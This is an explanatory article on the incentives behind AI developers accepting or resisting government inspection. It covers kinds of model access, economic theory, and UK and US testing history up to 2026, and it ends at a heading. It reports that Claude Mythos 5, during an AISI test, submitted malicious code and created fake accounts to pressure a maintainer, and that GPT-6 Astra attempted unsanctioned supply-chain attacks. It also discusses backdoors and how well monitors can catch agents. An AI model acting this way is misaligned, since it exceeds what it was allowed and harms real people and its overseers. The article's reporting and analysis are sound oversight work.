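# Why AI developers accept or resist government inspection: market access, regulatory precedent and secrecy about capabilities

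## What government inspection of an AI model involves, and what a developer gains or loses by it

Government inspection of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI model, its documents or its developer's practices by a public body or an outside evaluator acting on the public's behalf. Officials aim most of it at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Inspectors often test a model before customers can use it. Some places require companies by law to cooperate. Elsewhere cooperation is voluntary, and since 2023 companies' responses to requests have ranged from early agreement to long bargaining to refusal.

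In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for inspecting AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has an interest in models that can find and exploit software flaws.

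### What each kind of access shows

With black-box access, the most limited kind, an inspector sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs, much as a customer would. This is enough to learn whether the model will, for example, write a working attack on a piece of software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access on the grounds that the results show how the actual system would behave in practice. They show much less about inputs that nobody thought to try. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears.

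The results of black-box testing depend heavily on which version of the model the inspector tests. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. An inspector who tests the finished product therefore can't easily tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to show it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse and that evaluators can run with the classifiers off. This version gives a better idea of the upper limit of the model's abilities, but it could also do the most harm, since a malicious evaluator could use it directly in a cyberattack.

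Inspection can also include a model's hidden reasoning. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer may hide that text from customers or show them only a summary. The raw text helps an inspector distinguish a refusal or a suspiciously poor performance from a real limit on ability, and it can reveal dangerous reasoning that does not appear in the answer. But a rival could use the same text to train a competing model.

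Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them has a copy of the model. White-box access lets an inspector examine the weights or the model's internal computations. Full white-box access also lets the inspector retrain the model slightly ("fine-tuning") to bring out abilities that questions alone would miss. Partial versions are called grey-box access. For example, an inspector might see only the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, but Charnock and colleagues point out that even these can allow someone to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. An expert who can see activations (the model's internal values) and gradients (its training signals) may be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

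The developer doesn't have to hand over the file, though. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access, where inspectors run whatever procedures they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, copying is the only thing the inspector loses. (The vocabulary is not quite settled. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean rather different things to the two parties.)

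Training records show where the model's abilities came from. Charnock and colleagues describe a scale of disclosure for these records. At the lowest level, a developer lists the topics it excluded from the training data. At a middle level, it gives the share of material with dangerous uses. At the highest, it explains how it selected, filtered and synthesised the data, and lets inspectors query the datasets. An inspector can use this information to guess what a model may have learned and to choose tests for it, but a competitor could use the detailed version to copy the developer's methods. Sharing the developer's own test results carries a similar but smaller risk, and the developer may offer only a yes-or-no statement on whether its internal findings contradict the inspector's conclusions.

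None of this shows an inspector how the company behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these evaluators check whether monitoring actually covers the AI agents a company uses internally, what those agents are permitted to access, and what happens after an alarm. The drawback for the developer is that it can't fully control what the evaluator learns. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or an employee may mention a concern that management has never heard.

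The time allowed for an inspection matters as much as its depth. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to the January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues. A week is enough for standard tests and some improvised attacks, but leaves little time to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Four weeks leave time for both, but may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those four weeks, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

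How much of this access a sound audit needs is a separate research question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a rough rule that matters to developers: the stronger the access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

### Market access, precedent and secrecy

Market access is the ability to sell in a country or to a class of customers. A developer may gain it by accepting inspection or lose it by refusing. Most obviously, a government can ban a model or threaten to, either before or after its release. In June 2026, the United States used export controls against models that Anthropic had already put on sale. Governments are also large customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter ones for health and defence, which would make inspection a condition of sale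 without a law that compels it. A weaker commercial benefit is that private customers and insurers may trust a product more after an independent inspection.

Precedent cost is the expected burden of later, more intrusive demands that become more likely because a company accepted the current one. A company that lets officials test one model for a week shows that testing is feasible and helps train the officials. The next year, they may ask for a month of testing or for the model's weights, and they will find it easier to ask every developer.

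But precedent can also work in a company's favour. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers mostly grant deep access through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The first company to negotiate has a good chance of drafting the template. If a legislature later copies it, rivals will have to follow a procedure designed for another company's systems and release schedule. Precedent can therefore help or hurt a company, probably depending on whether it expects to be involved when officials write the next version.

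Capability secrecy means keeping rivals from learning what a model can do, how it was made and when it will appear. Training records and white-box access are the main risks to methods, while even the mildest black-box test exposes capabilities if it takes place before release. The release date can leak through evaluators' schedules. It is also not always clear who will end up with the information. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, and a government agency's reporting lines may change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described an informal arrangement under which staff report to a White House office. Neither article describes a leak, but a company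 that agreed to share its secrets with a technical office in the Commerce Department might reasonably ask who reads them now.

### The economic theories behind the incentives

The classic argument that the developer of a safe model should want everyone to check it comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller, for example, has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may put any true statement on the label or leave it blank. A careful buyer will assume that a box with a blank label is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

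The general version ranks the possible qualities by what buyers would pay for them, p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and so on. A seller with quality i can always disclose it and collect pᵢ, so will never accept less by being vague. If a vague statement covers several qualities, buyers will pay at most some average of their prices, which is less than the best seller in the group could get by disclosing. That seller therefore discloses, then the second best does so for the same reason, and so on until only the worst has any reason to stay vague. More surprisingly, Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist, which makes it relevant to an industry with few sellers.

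Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about what he called games of persuasion, such as a regulated firm selecting which data to show a regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding something, the regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything. On this view, a regulator should assume that a developer that refuses inspection is hiding something very unfavourable.

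The trouble is that frontier AI breaks most of the assumptions.

- Disclosure is expensive. The apples are still worth the same after the buyer has counted them, but a training method may be worth a good deal less once a rival has heard about it. A developer with an excellent model could stay silent for that reason alone.
- The developer may not know the answer. Tests for dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, and the model in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows what follows: when a seller's own tests sometimes fail to give a result, sellers with bad results can hide among those with none, and buyers may take silence at face value.
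- Officials may not know that anything is missing. They can hardly be sceptical about an internal model whose existence they haven't heard of.
- Truthfulness isn't free to check. Banks tend to game their stress tests, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI firms would have considerable leeway to do something similar with the information they share.
- There is no single scale of quality. Great skill at finding software flaws is good news for a customer in the security business and alarming news for a safety regulator, so the same disclosure can raise the price and invite a restriction.

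Grossman also considered qualities that are too costly to verify. In that case, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers should distrust anyone who offers less than a full one. Warranties seem unlikely to make the argument work for the worst risks from AI, because no company could pay out on a warranty against a catastrophe.

Research on arms control better explains why someone with nothing to hide might refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't make more deals when arms races cost both sides money that a deal would save. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to expose cheating but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Their main example is Iraq after the Gulf War, which obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although, on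 their account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The rest of the world wrongly inferred that Iraq was hiding something, much as Grossman's buyers would have.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model also shows when inspectors are unnecessary. Let S be the surplus that a deal creates, G what a state gains if it succeeds in arming secretly, k the cost of trying, λ the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that outside intelligence spots an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and δ the weight on the next period. A deal without any inspections can hold if

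δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater would lose if caught, multiplied by τ, the chance of being caught. The right side is the temptation to cheat. When τ is high enough from a distance, on-site inspection is unnecessary. This is why the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only large warships, whose construction spies could verify. The closest AI equivalent is a promise about how a public product behaves, which a government can check by buying an account. A government has no similar way to check promises about unreleased models or internal practices from outside.

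*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the trade-off to AI, drawing on a related paper by Vaynman and Volpe. The harder it is to distinguish a technology's forbidden uses from its permitted ones, the more an inspector has to see. The more closely those uses are integrated, the more an inspection reveals that is unrelated to the rule. AI has both problems, since the same set of weights may be used to write ordinary software and to attack it.

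However, the analogy has a major flaw, because the inspector in Coe and Vaynman's model is the enemy. A government that inspects OpenAI isn't usually trying to sell a competing chatbot, so the inspection does this harm only if information gets from the official to a rival. Locked rooms, company-owned laptops and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor all make that less likely. A developer can also go to court over a breach, which hostile states can't do. Developers therefore ought to be easier to satisfy than Iraq was. Foreign inspectors may be a partial exception if the company suspects that their government favours one of its own country's developers.

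Inspection imposes costs on the company that undergoes it, but a company may still ask for it because it can also raise competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a dominant firm may prefer this strategy to undercutting competitors on price, because it doesn't have to sell at a loss in the meantime and profits even if the competitors survive. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if, at the firm's existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a testing rule raised the market price by $3 a unit and the leader's average cost by $1, the leader would gain $2 a unit.

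The theory that a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs underlies the suspicion that big AI companies welcome regulation to keep small ones out. It may be right in particular cases, but Salop and Scheffman were describing one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that take the price as given, whereas several very large companies develop frontier models and all can afford a compliance department. Rules for the most capable models also fall on the leader first and may spare the fringe. If customers can switch to a cheap model from a developer the rule doesn't reach, the price will barely rise. Where inspection is voluntary, the burden falls on the developers that agree to it. Charnock and colleagues, writing on embedded assessments, warn that these companies would take on legal and reputational risks while those that stay out are shielded. A developer's consent to inspection raises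 a rival's costs only if it leads to a rule that binds the rival.

A company may also consent to inspection in the hope of avoiding regulation altogether. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat consumers who might organise politically much like a competitor who might enter a market. Organising takes effort, so firms can deter it by restraining themselves just enough. Suppose a campaign for a strict law would take its supporters 10 units of effort and bring them benefits worth 15, so they would campaign. If the industry first volunteers a restraint worth 6 to them, the law would add only 9, less than the effort required, and they would not campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups, used as a measure of the threat of regulation, went up. Later experiments in *Does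 Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, most strongly when every company in an industry took part.

Inspection is an odd restraint to volunteer in order to head off legislation. A factory that cuts its emissions gives campaigners less to complain about, but a developer that admits testers may give them new complaints, along with the expertise to draft a law. That would make political action easier, which works against the strategy. The finding about full participation is also a problem, since one conspicuous refusal may be enough to sustain the demand for legislation.

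### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up to show how the incentives combine. A government offers two companies $400m each in extra sales if they submit every new model for inspection. One company leads the field and the other is some way behind. The leader values its lead at $10bn and sees a 2% chance of losing it through a leak from inspection. Both companies see a 25% chance that accepting will lead to later demands costing $800m.

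| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Sales gained | $400m | $400m |
| Cost of delay | $150m | $60m |
| Cost of leak risk | $200m | $20m |
| Cost of precedent | $200m | $200m |
| Total cost | $550m | $280m |
| Net result of accepting | −$150m | +$120m |

The leader refuses inspection while the follower accepts it. The table does not measure how safe either model is, so an observer could not justifiably use Grossman's reasoning to conclude that the leader's model is dangerous.

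A concession from the inspectors could change the leader's decision. Suppose they agree to work on the leader's premises and take nothing away, and the leader's estimate of the leak risk drops from 2% to 0.2%. The expected loss from a leak falls to $20m and the total cost to $370m, so the leader accepts with $30m to spare. The tipping point is a leak risk of 0.5%. A threat could also be enough on its own. If the leak risk stays at 2% but refusing carries a 20% chance of losing a market worth $2bn, accepting is worth another $400m. That brings its benefit to $800m, against a cost of $550m. The tipping point here is a 7.5% chance of losing the market.

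The follower's decision can also change the leader's. If officials will demand more once any company has signed, the leader's signature adds little to those demands after the follower has signed. Without the $200m cost of precedent, the leader's cost falls to $350m, so it now accepts inspection. Companies would then resist for a long time and sign in a quick rush, even though nobody's opinion of inspection had changed.

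The 2% is the weak point, because nobody has a long record of AI inspections from which to estimate it. At $10bn, each percentage point is worth $100m, so a nervous executive and a relaxed one could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Telling a competitive motive from the others

Companies seldom say that they turned down an inspection to protect a competitive lead. They're more likely to cite security, the burden on staff or the law. These can be good reasons, and the evidence tends to look the same whichever reason is true. In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, David Robusto, an analyst who had compared the documentation of seven models for the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke of "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy". He also said that full documentation takes a lot of time and resources.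 Either could explain thin documentation. Similarly, when lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. A company might make that claim to guard its code or because its engineers sincerely prefer to test outputs.

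It helps to find a condition that matters to only one motive and see whether the company's answer changes with it.

What a company withholds is probably the best evidence of whether it resists inspection for competitive or security reasons. A release date or the mixture of the training data is valuable to a rival but of little use to a terrorist, while the reverse is nearly true of a list of prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. A company that readily shares the prompts but fights to withhold the release date or data mixture is behaving competitively, whatever it says about security. How long it guards the information is also evidence, because commercial secrets lose value as rivals catch up, while a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. A security explanation is less plausible if contractors or business partners already have similar access under looser controls. If a company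 drops its objections when offered a locked room for the inspection, that is little evidence of its motive, because the room would reassure it about either concern.

A developer's claim that it lacks the staff for an inspection is easier to test. A company that is short of people should accept a later date, a standard contract or a smaller team of inspectors. If it still refuses, or if it finds the staff for another government's tests in the same month, the explanation becomes less convincing. This inference is weaker for small developers, for whom a month of an engineer's time may be a serious loss.

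If a developer resists inspection for legal reasons, its objections should vary with the law. Charnock and colleagues recount that a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a breach, and an AI developer could reasonably fear the same for an inspector's notes. A developer with this concern should soften its objection if it gets an agreed procedure for court demands or a statutory protection, and should raise the same objection wherever the law is similar. A developer that mainly fears embarrassment would instead fight publication, with little resistance to the inspection itself.

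If a company refuses inspection on ethical grounds, because it objects to what an agency would do with the model or the findings, it should keep refusing even when offered more sales or better secrecy. One would also expect it to refuse to sell to the agency. It should be willing to show the same material to an inspector whose purposes it accepts.

A company worried that inspection will set a precedent for further demands will often grant access but resist committing to it. For example, it may allow a single test but refuse to sign a standing agreement, or lobby against a bill that would require what it already does. It may also give a private evaluator all the access it denies a government one. That could have other explanations, such as the private evaluator's greater skill or better security, which need checking before the choice is attributed to worry about precedent.

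Internal emails and board papers would be the best evidence of a developer's motives, but they usually emerge only through litigation or an official inquiry. The next best evidence is how the developer behaves after a single term of the inspection changes. Its own statements come third, and they deserve more weight when they embarrass it. Inferences by competitors and commentators come last. Even good evidence may not point to a single motive. In the invented example, inspection had three drawbacks for the leading developer, and removing either the leak risk or the precedent would have been enough to change its answer, so it would be a mistake to call either one the real reason.

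## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026: access promised, delayed, withheld and restored

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Every test it has run on an unreleased model required the company's agreement, so its record since 2023 shows how companies respond when inspection is voluntary.

### What the companies promised in 2023

In June 2023, before AISI existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The better-known promise came on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, when those three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others joined a group of governments in a statement on safety testing. The companies accepted that governments had a role in testing the next generation of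 models before and after deployment, and agreed to work with them on tests for dangers to national security, safety and society.

Sunak presented this as an agreement to test new models before release, and journalists later judged the companies by that description. The actual commitment was looser. It set no minimum testing time or level of access, and it did not require an American company to work with the British institute as well as the American one. "Priority access" is looser still, since a company could keep that promise by giving Britain access first on launch day.

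### The complaints of spring 2024

By April 2024, most of the leading developers had not let AISI test their models before release, according to Politico. Anthropic had launched new models in March without giving AISI access, and OpenAI and Meta were about to do the same. London-based Google DeepMind had come closest to giving pre-release access, by letting AISI test its most capable Gemini models before their full release.

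Company insiders told Politico they feared setting a precedent, because other countries would want whatever Britain got. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected publicly to separate hurdles in every jurisdiction and added that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

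Clark's explanation looks sincere in hindsight, because Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June. Clegg's objection turned out to have a practical answer, because one round of testing could serve two governments. AISI passed its Sonnet results to the American institute under an agreement between the two governments, and later in 2024 the institutes jointly tested an updated Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The fear of precedent was about half right. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but testing by AISI was still voluntary two years later.

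The companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to consider, as appropriate, the results of evaluations by outsiders such as independent testers, their home governments, and other bodies those governments deemed appropriate. This wording became important later because an American company could use it to argue in good faith that Washington had some say in whether AISI should test its models.

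### Google DeepMind and the meaning of "release"

The 2025 dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public in March under the label "experimental". Google published detailed safety documentation only weeks later. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

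Much of this depends on what counts as a release. If an experimental version doesn't count, a company can let the public use a model, give it to AISI the following week, and still say that testing came before release. The Bletchley statement has no definition that settles this.

Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were worried about Google DeepMind's "novel way to release new models", while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies. All three companies were still sharing models with the British and American institutes. Hersey interpreted this as an attempt to avoid strict rules in both countries, the strategy Maxwell and colleagues described for factories. That is an inference about motive, and it doesn't fit Google's conduct well. A company that volunteers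 for inspection to prevent a law should avoid giving 60 legislators a grievance. Either Google thought a British law was unlikely anyway, or the pressure to launch mattered more.

### What Anthropic gained from the Mythos tests

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as too powerful for general release. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that claim, so outsiders had reason to doubt it. AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, and its findings were public within a week of the announcement.

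AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

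AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview helped Anthropic considerably. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the results as independent support for the company's claims. Readers would have discounted similar tests by a consultancy Anthropic had paid. AISI had been measuring models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its competitors on the same tasks. It also published the limits of its evidence, which probably made the favourable findings more convincing. The model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", and neither network had active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10,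 according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Like Grossman's seller, Anthropic gained by letting someone open the box, although the same results also gave regulators a reason to worry.

An inspector can also find faults that the developer missed. In July 2026, AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI concluded that no real-world harm resulted. The finding was important to Anthropic,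 but AISI also made it public in an incident report on 4 August.

So an inspector without legal powers can still embarrass a company, but it can't stop a launch or insist on a second visit. Agreeing to inspection is therefore fairly low-risk for the developer, which gains credibility and free expertise and can decline next time if the arrangement goes badly. For the public, the weakness is that an institute that needs an invitation has a reason to be gentle. AISI's published work gives little sign of this. Besides the August report, it published a study on 28 September, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which found that OpenAI's model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. However, the study appeared more than three weeks after the model's release, too late for the public to consider the finding before launch.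 Outsiders also cannot know what AISI has chosen not to publish.

### September 2026: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had done so. Anthropic's announcement described the model, which has relaxed safeguards, as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and others.

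The Financial Times, which broke the story, used the word "declined", and others repeated it. The news raised fears in Britain. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported concern that only the US government would review frontier models.

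On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

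The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The second was "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason makes some sense. If a model can find flaws in American government software, the government would want to fix them before anyone else has the model, even an ally. But this justifies a head start of days or weeks, and only for models with strong hacking skills. The point about nationality would apply indefinitely and to any model, even one that was useless for hacking.

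Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

### The reversal, and the tests since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with Washington. The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said AISI would keep its pre-release access to frontier models.

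The administration's reasons for changing its mind aren't public. Its attitude to AI safety seemed to be shifting more generally, since two days before the reversal its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. AISI had also just tightened its security. After the July incident it paused its riskiest cyber tests, and according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it introduced real-time monitoring and stricter controls on internet access before resuming most of its work around 1 October. These changes might have reassured American officials, though no official is on record as having raised concerns about AISI's security.

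The institute's publications since then suggest that both companies kept working with it. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published parallel investigations of what Mythos 5 had done in July. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of the two OpenAI models on AISI's new "Zero Energy" network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The network had been through a security design review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models still got in and solved it.

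A day later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) drew on AISI's tests of models before deployment to examine how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They had been tracking these properties since May, so the report alone doesn't show that developers gave AISI new models after the reversal.

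### Did Anthropic decline, or comply?

"Declined" is fair if AISI asked for the model and Anthropic said no, but it also implies that the decision was Anthropic's own, which is much less certain. The events of 1 September have at least four possible explanations.

- **Secrecy or precedent.** Anthropic may have wanted to keep the model's abilities from leaking, or to avoid entrenching British inspection. But AISI had already tested Mythos Preview in April, a newer version in May and Mythos 5 in July, the last of these without its safeguards. It's hard to see what had changed by September to make either worry decisive.
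- **Annoyance at the August report.** The timing fits, since AISI had published its account of the Mythos 5 incident four weeks earlier. However, Anthropic limited the model to American organisations in general and did not single out AISI. Its cooperation on the October investigations also counts against a serious falling-out.
- **AISI wasn't ready.** The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and Mythos 5.1 was a model for cybersecurity and life sciences. This may have made early access less useful, but it can't explain leaving AISI out altogether. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra during the same pause by simulating the whole environment, so that nothing the model did could reach a real system. It could presumably have done the same for Mythos 5.1.
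- **Washington.** The US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June and lifted them soon afterwards. Anthropic's announcement tied foreign access to talks with that government, and the senior official later described a policy covering every new frontier model. Politico's own wording was that Anthropic appeared to have agreed.

The last explanation is the most likely, mainly because Anthropic tied foreign access to talks with Washington more than three weeks before Politico reported any request, so it didn't get the excuse from the news. A change in Anthropic's behaviour after the request ended would be stronger evidence. Narayan's statement in October suggests such a change, but it was a minister's assurance about future access, and AISI's security had improved over the same weeks, which could also explain the change.

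AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. This is hard to explain if the policy covered every frontier model. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time. The request may have reached OpenAI later, or OpenAI may have felt freer to ignore it because its models had not been banned from export that summer. The administration has not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders can't check whether the policy existed in the form the official described, or when it began. It therefore remains possible that Anthropic was more cautious than Washington required.

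The evidence for a second refusal is weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted one in late September, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the 22nd. The article relies on Politico's report of the White House request, and neither company confirmed what it had done with those models.

### When the home government objects

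Even if Anthropic was complying with Washington's September request, it still made a choice, because nothing on the public record suggests that the request had the force of law. But a request from a government that has recently stopped a company's exports is much harder to refuse than one from AISI. To use made-up figures, suppose an AISI test is worth $20m to a developer in credibility and advice, and another export ban would cost it $500m. The expected cost of defying Washington would then exceed the value of the test if doing so raised the chance of a ban by more than four percentage points. A developer could therefore refuse AISI access even if it valued the institute's work highly and had no objection to being inspected.

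This resistance differed from that of spring 2024, when companies had their own objections and Britain could address them by sharing results with the Americans and learning to run tests quickly. In September 2026 there was little AISI could offer Anthropic, because the US government made the decision that mattered, whether or not Anthropic had objections of its own.

On paper, the White House asked only to go first, but a rule about order can also restrict access. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch. If American testers take 10 days, AISI has 20. If they take 28, AISI has two, and if they take all 30, it has none, even though no official has denied it access. The developer could delay the launch, but every week of delay gives its rivals time to catch up, and AISI has no power to require it. A promise of testing "before release" therefore doesn't guarantee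 AISI any time to test when others go first.

The reversal allows companies to share models with AISI again but doesn't require them to, which is less than Britain had wanted from Bletchley. A future US administration could also repeat the request. Britain could make AISI's tests a condition of selling to its government, which would give companies a commercial reason to press Washington for an exception. That would work best for models that a company wants to sell widely. It would have done little to secure access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't yet offering to British customers.

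## American testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026, and the offer to trade them for relief from state law

The US AI Safety Institute began work in 2024 with no more legal power over developers than its British counterpart, so it relied on written agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic signed

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The two sides would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute, working with AISI, planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.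 Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding.

NIST announced the memoranda without publishing them. In its statement, it didn't say how many days testers would have before a launch, whether they would get versions without safeguards, or what they could publish. Either a week with the finished product or two months with one without safeguards would have fit the published description. Dataconomy (2024) reported that details were already scarce at the start of August, when OpenAI's plan to give the institute early access became known. The article linked the plan to criticism of OpenAI for disbanding a unit that worked on controlling "superintelligent" systems.

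Some test results were published. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the joint American and British tests and refers readers to a longer technical report. The public could therefore learn more about the findings than about the testing OpenAI had agreed to allow.

### The flaws that government testers found in 2025

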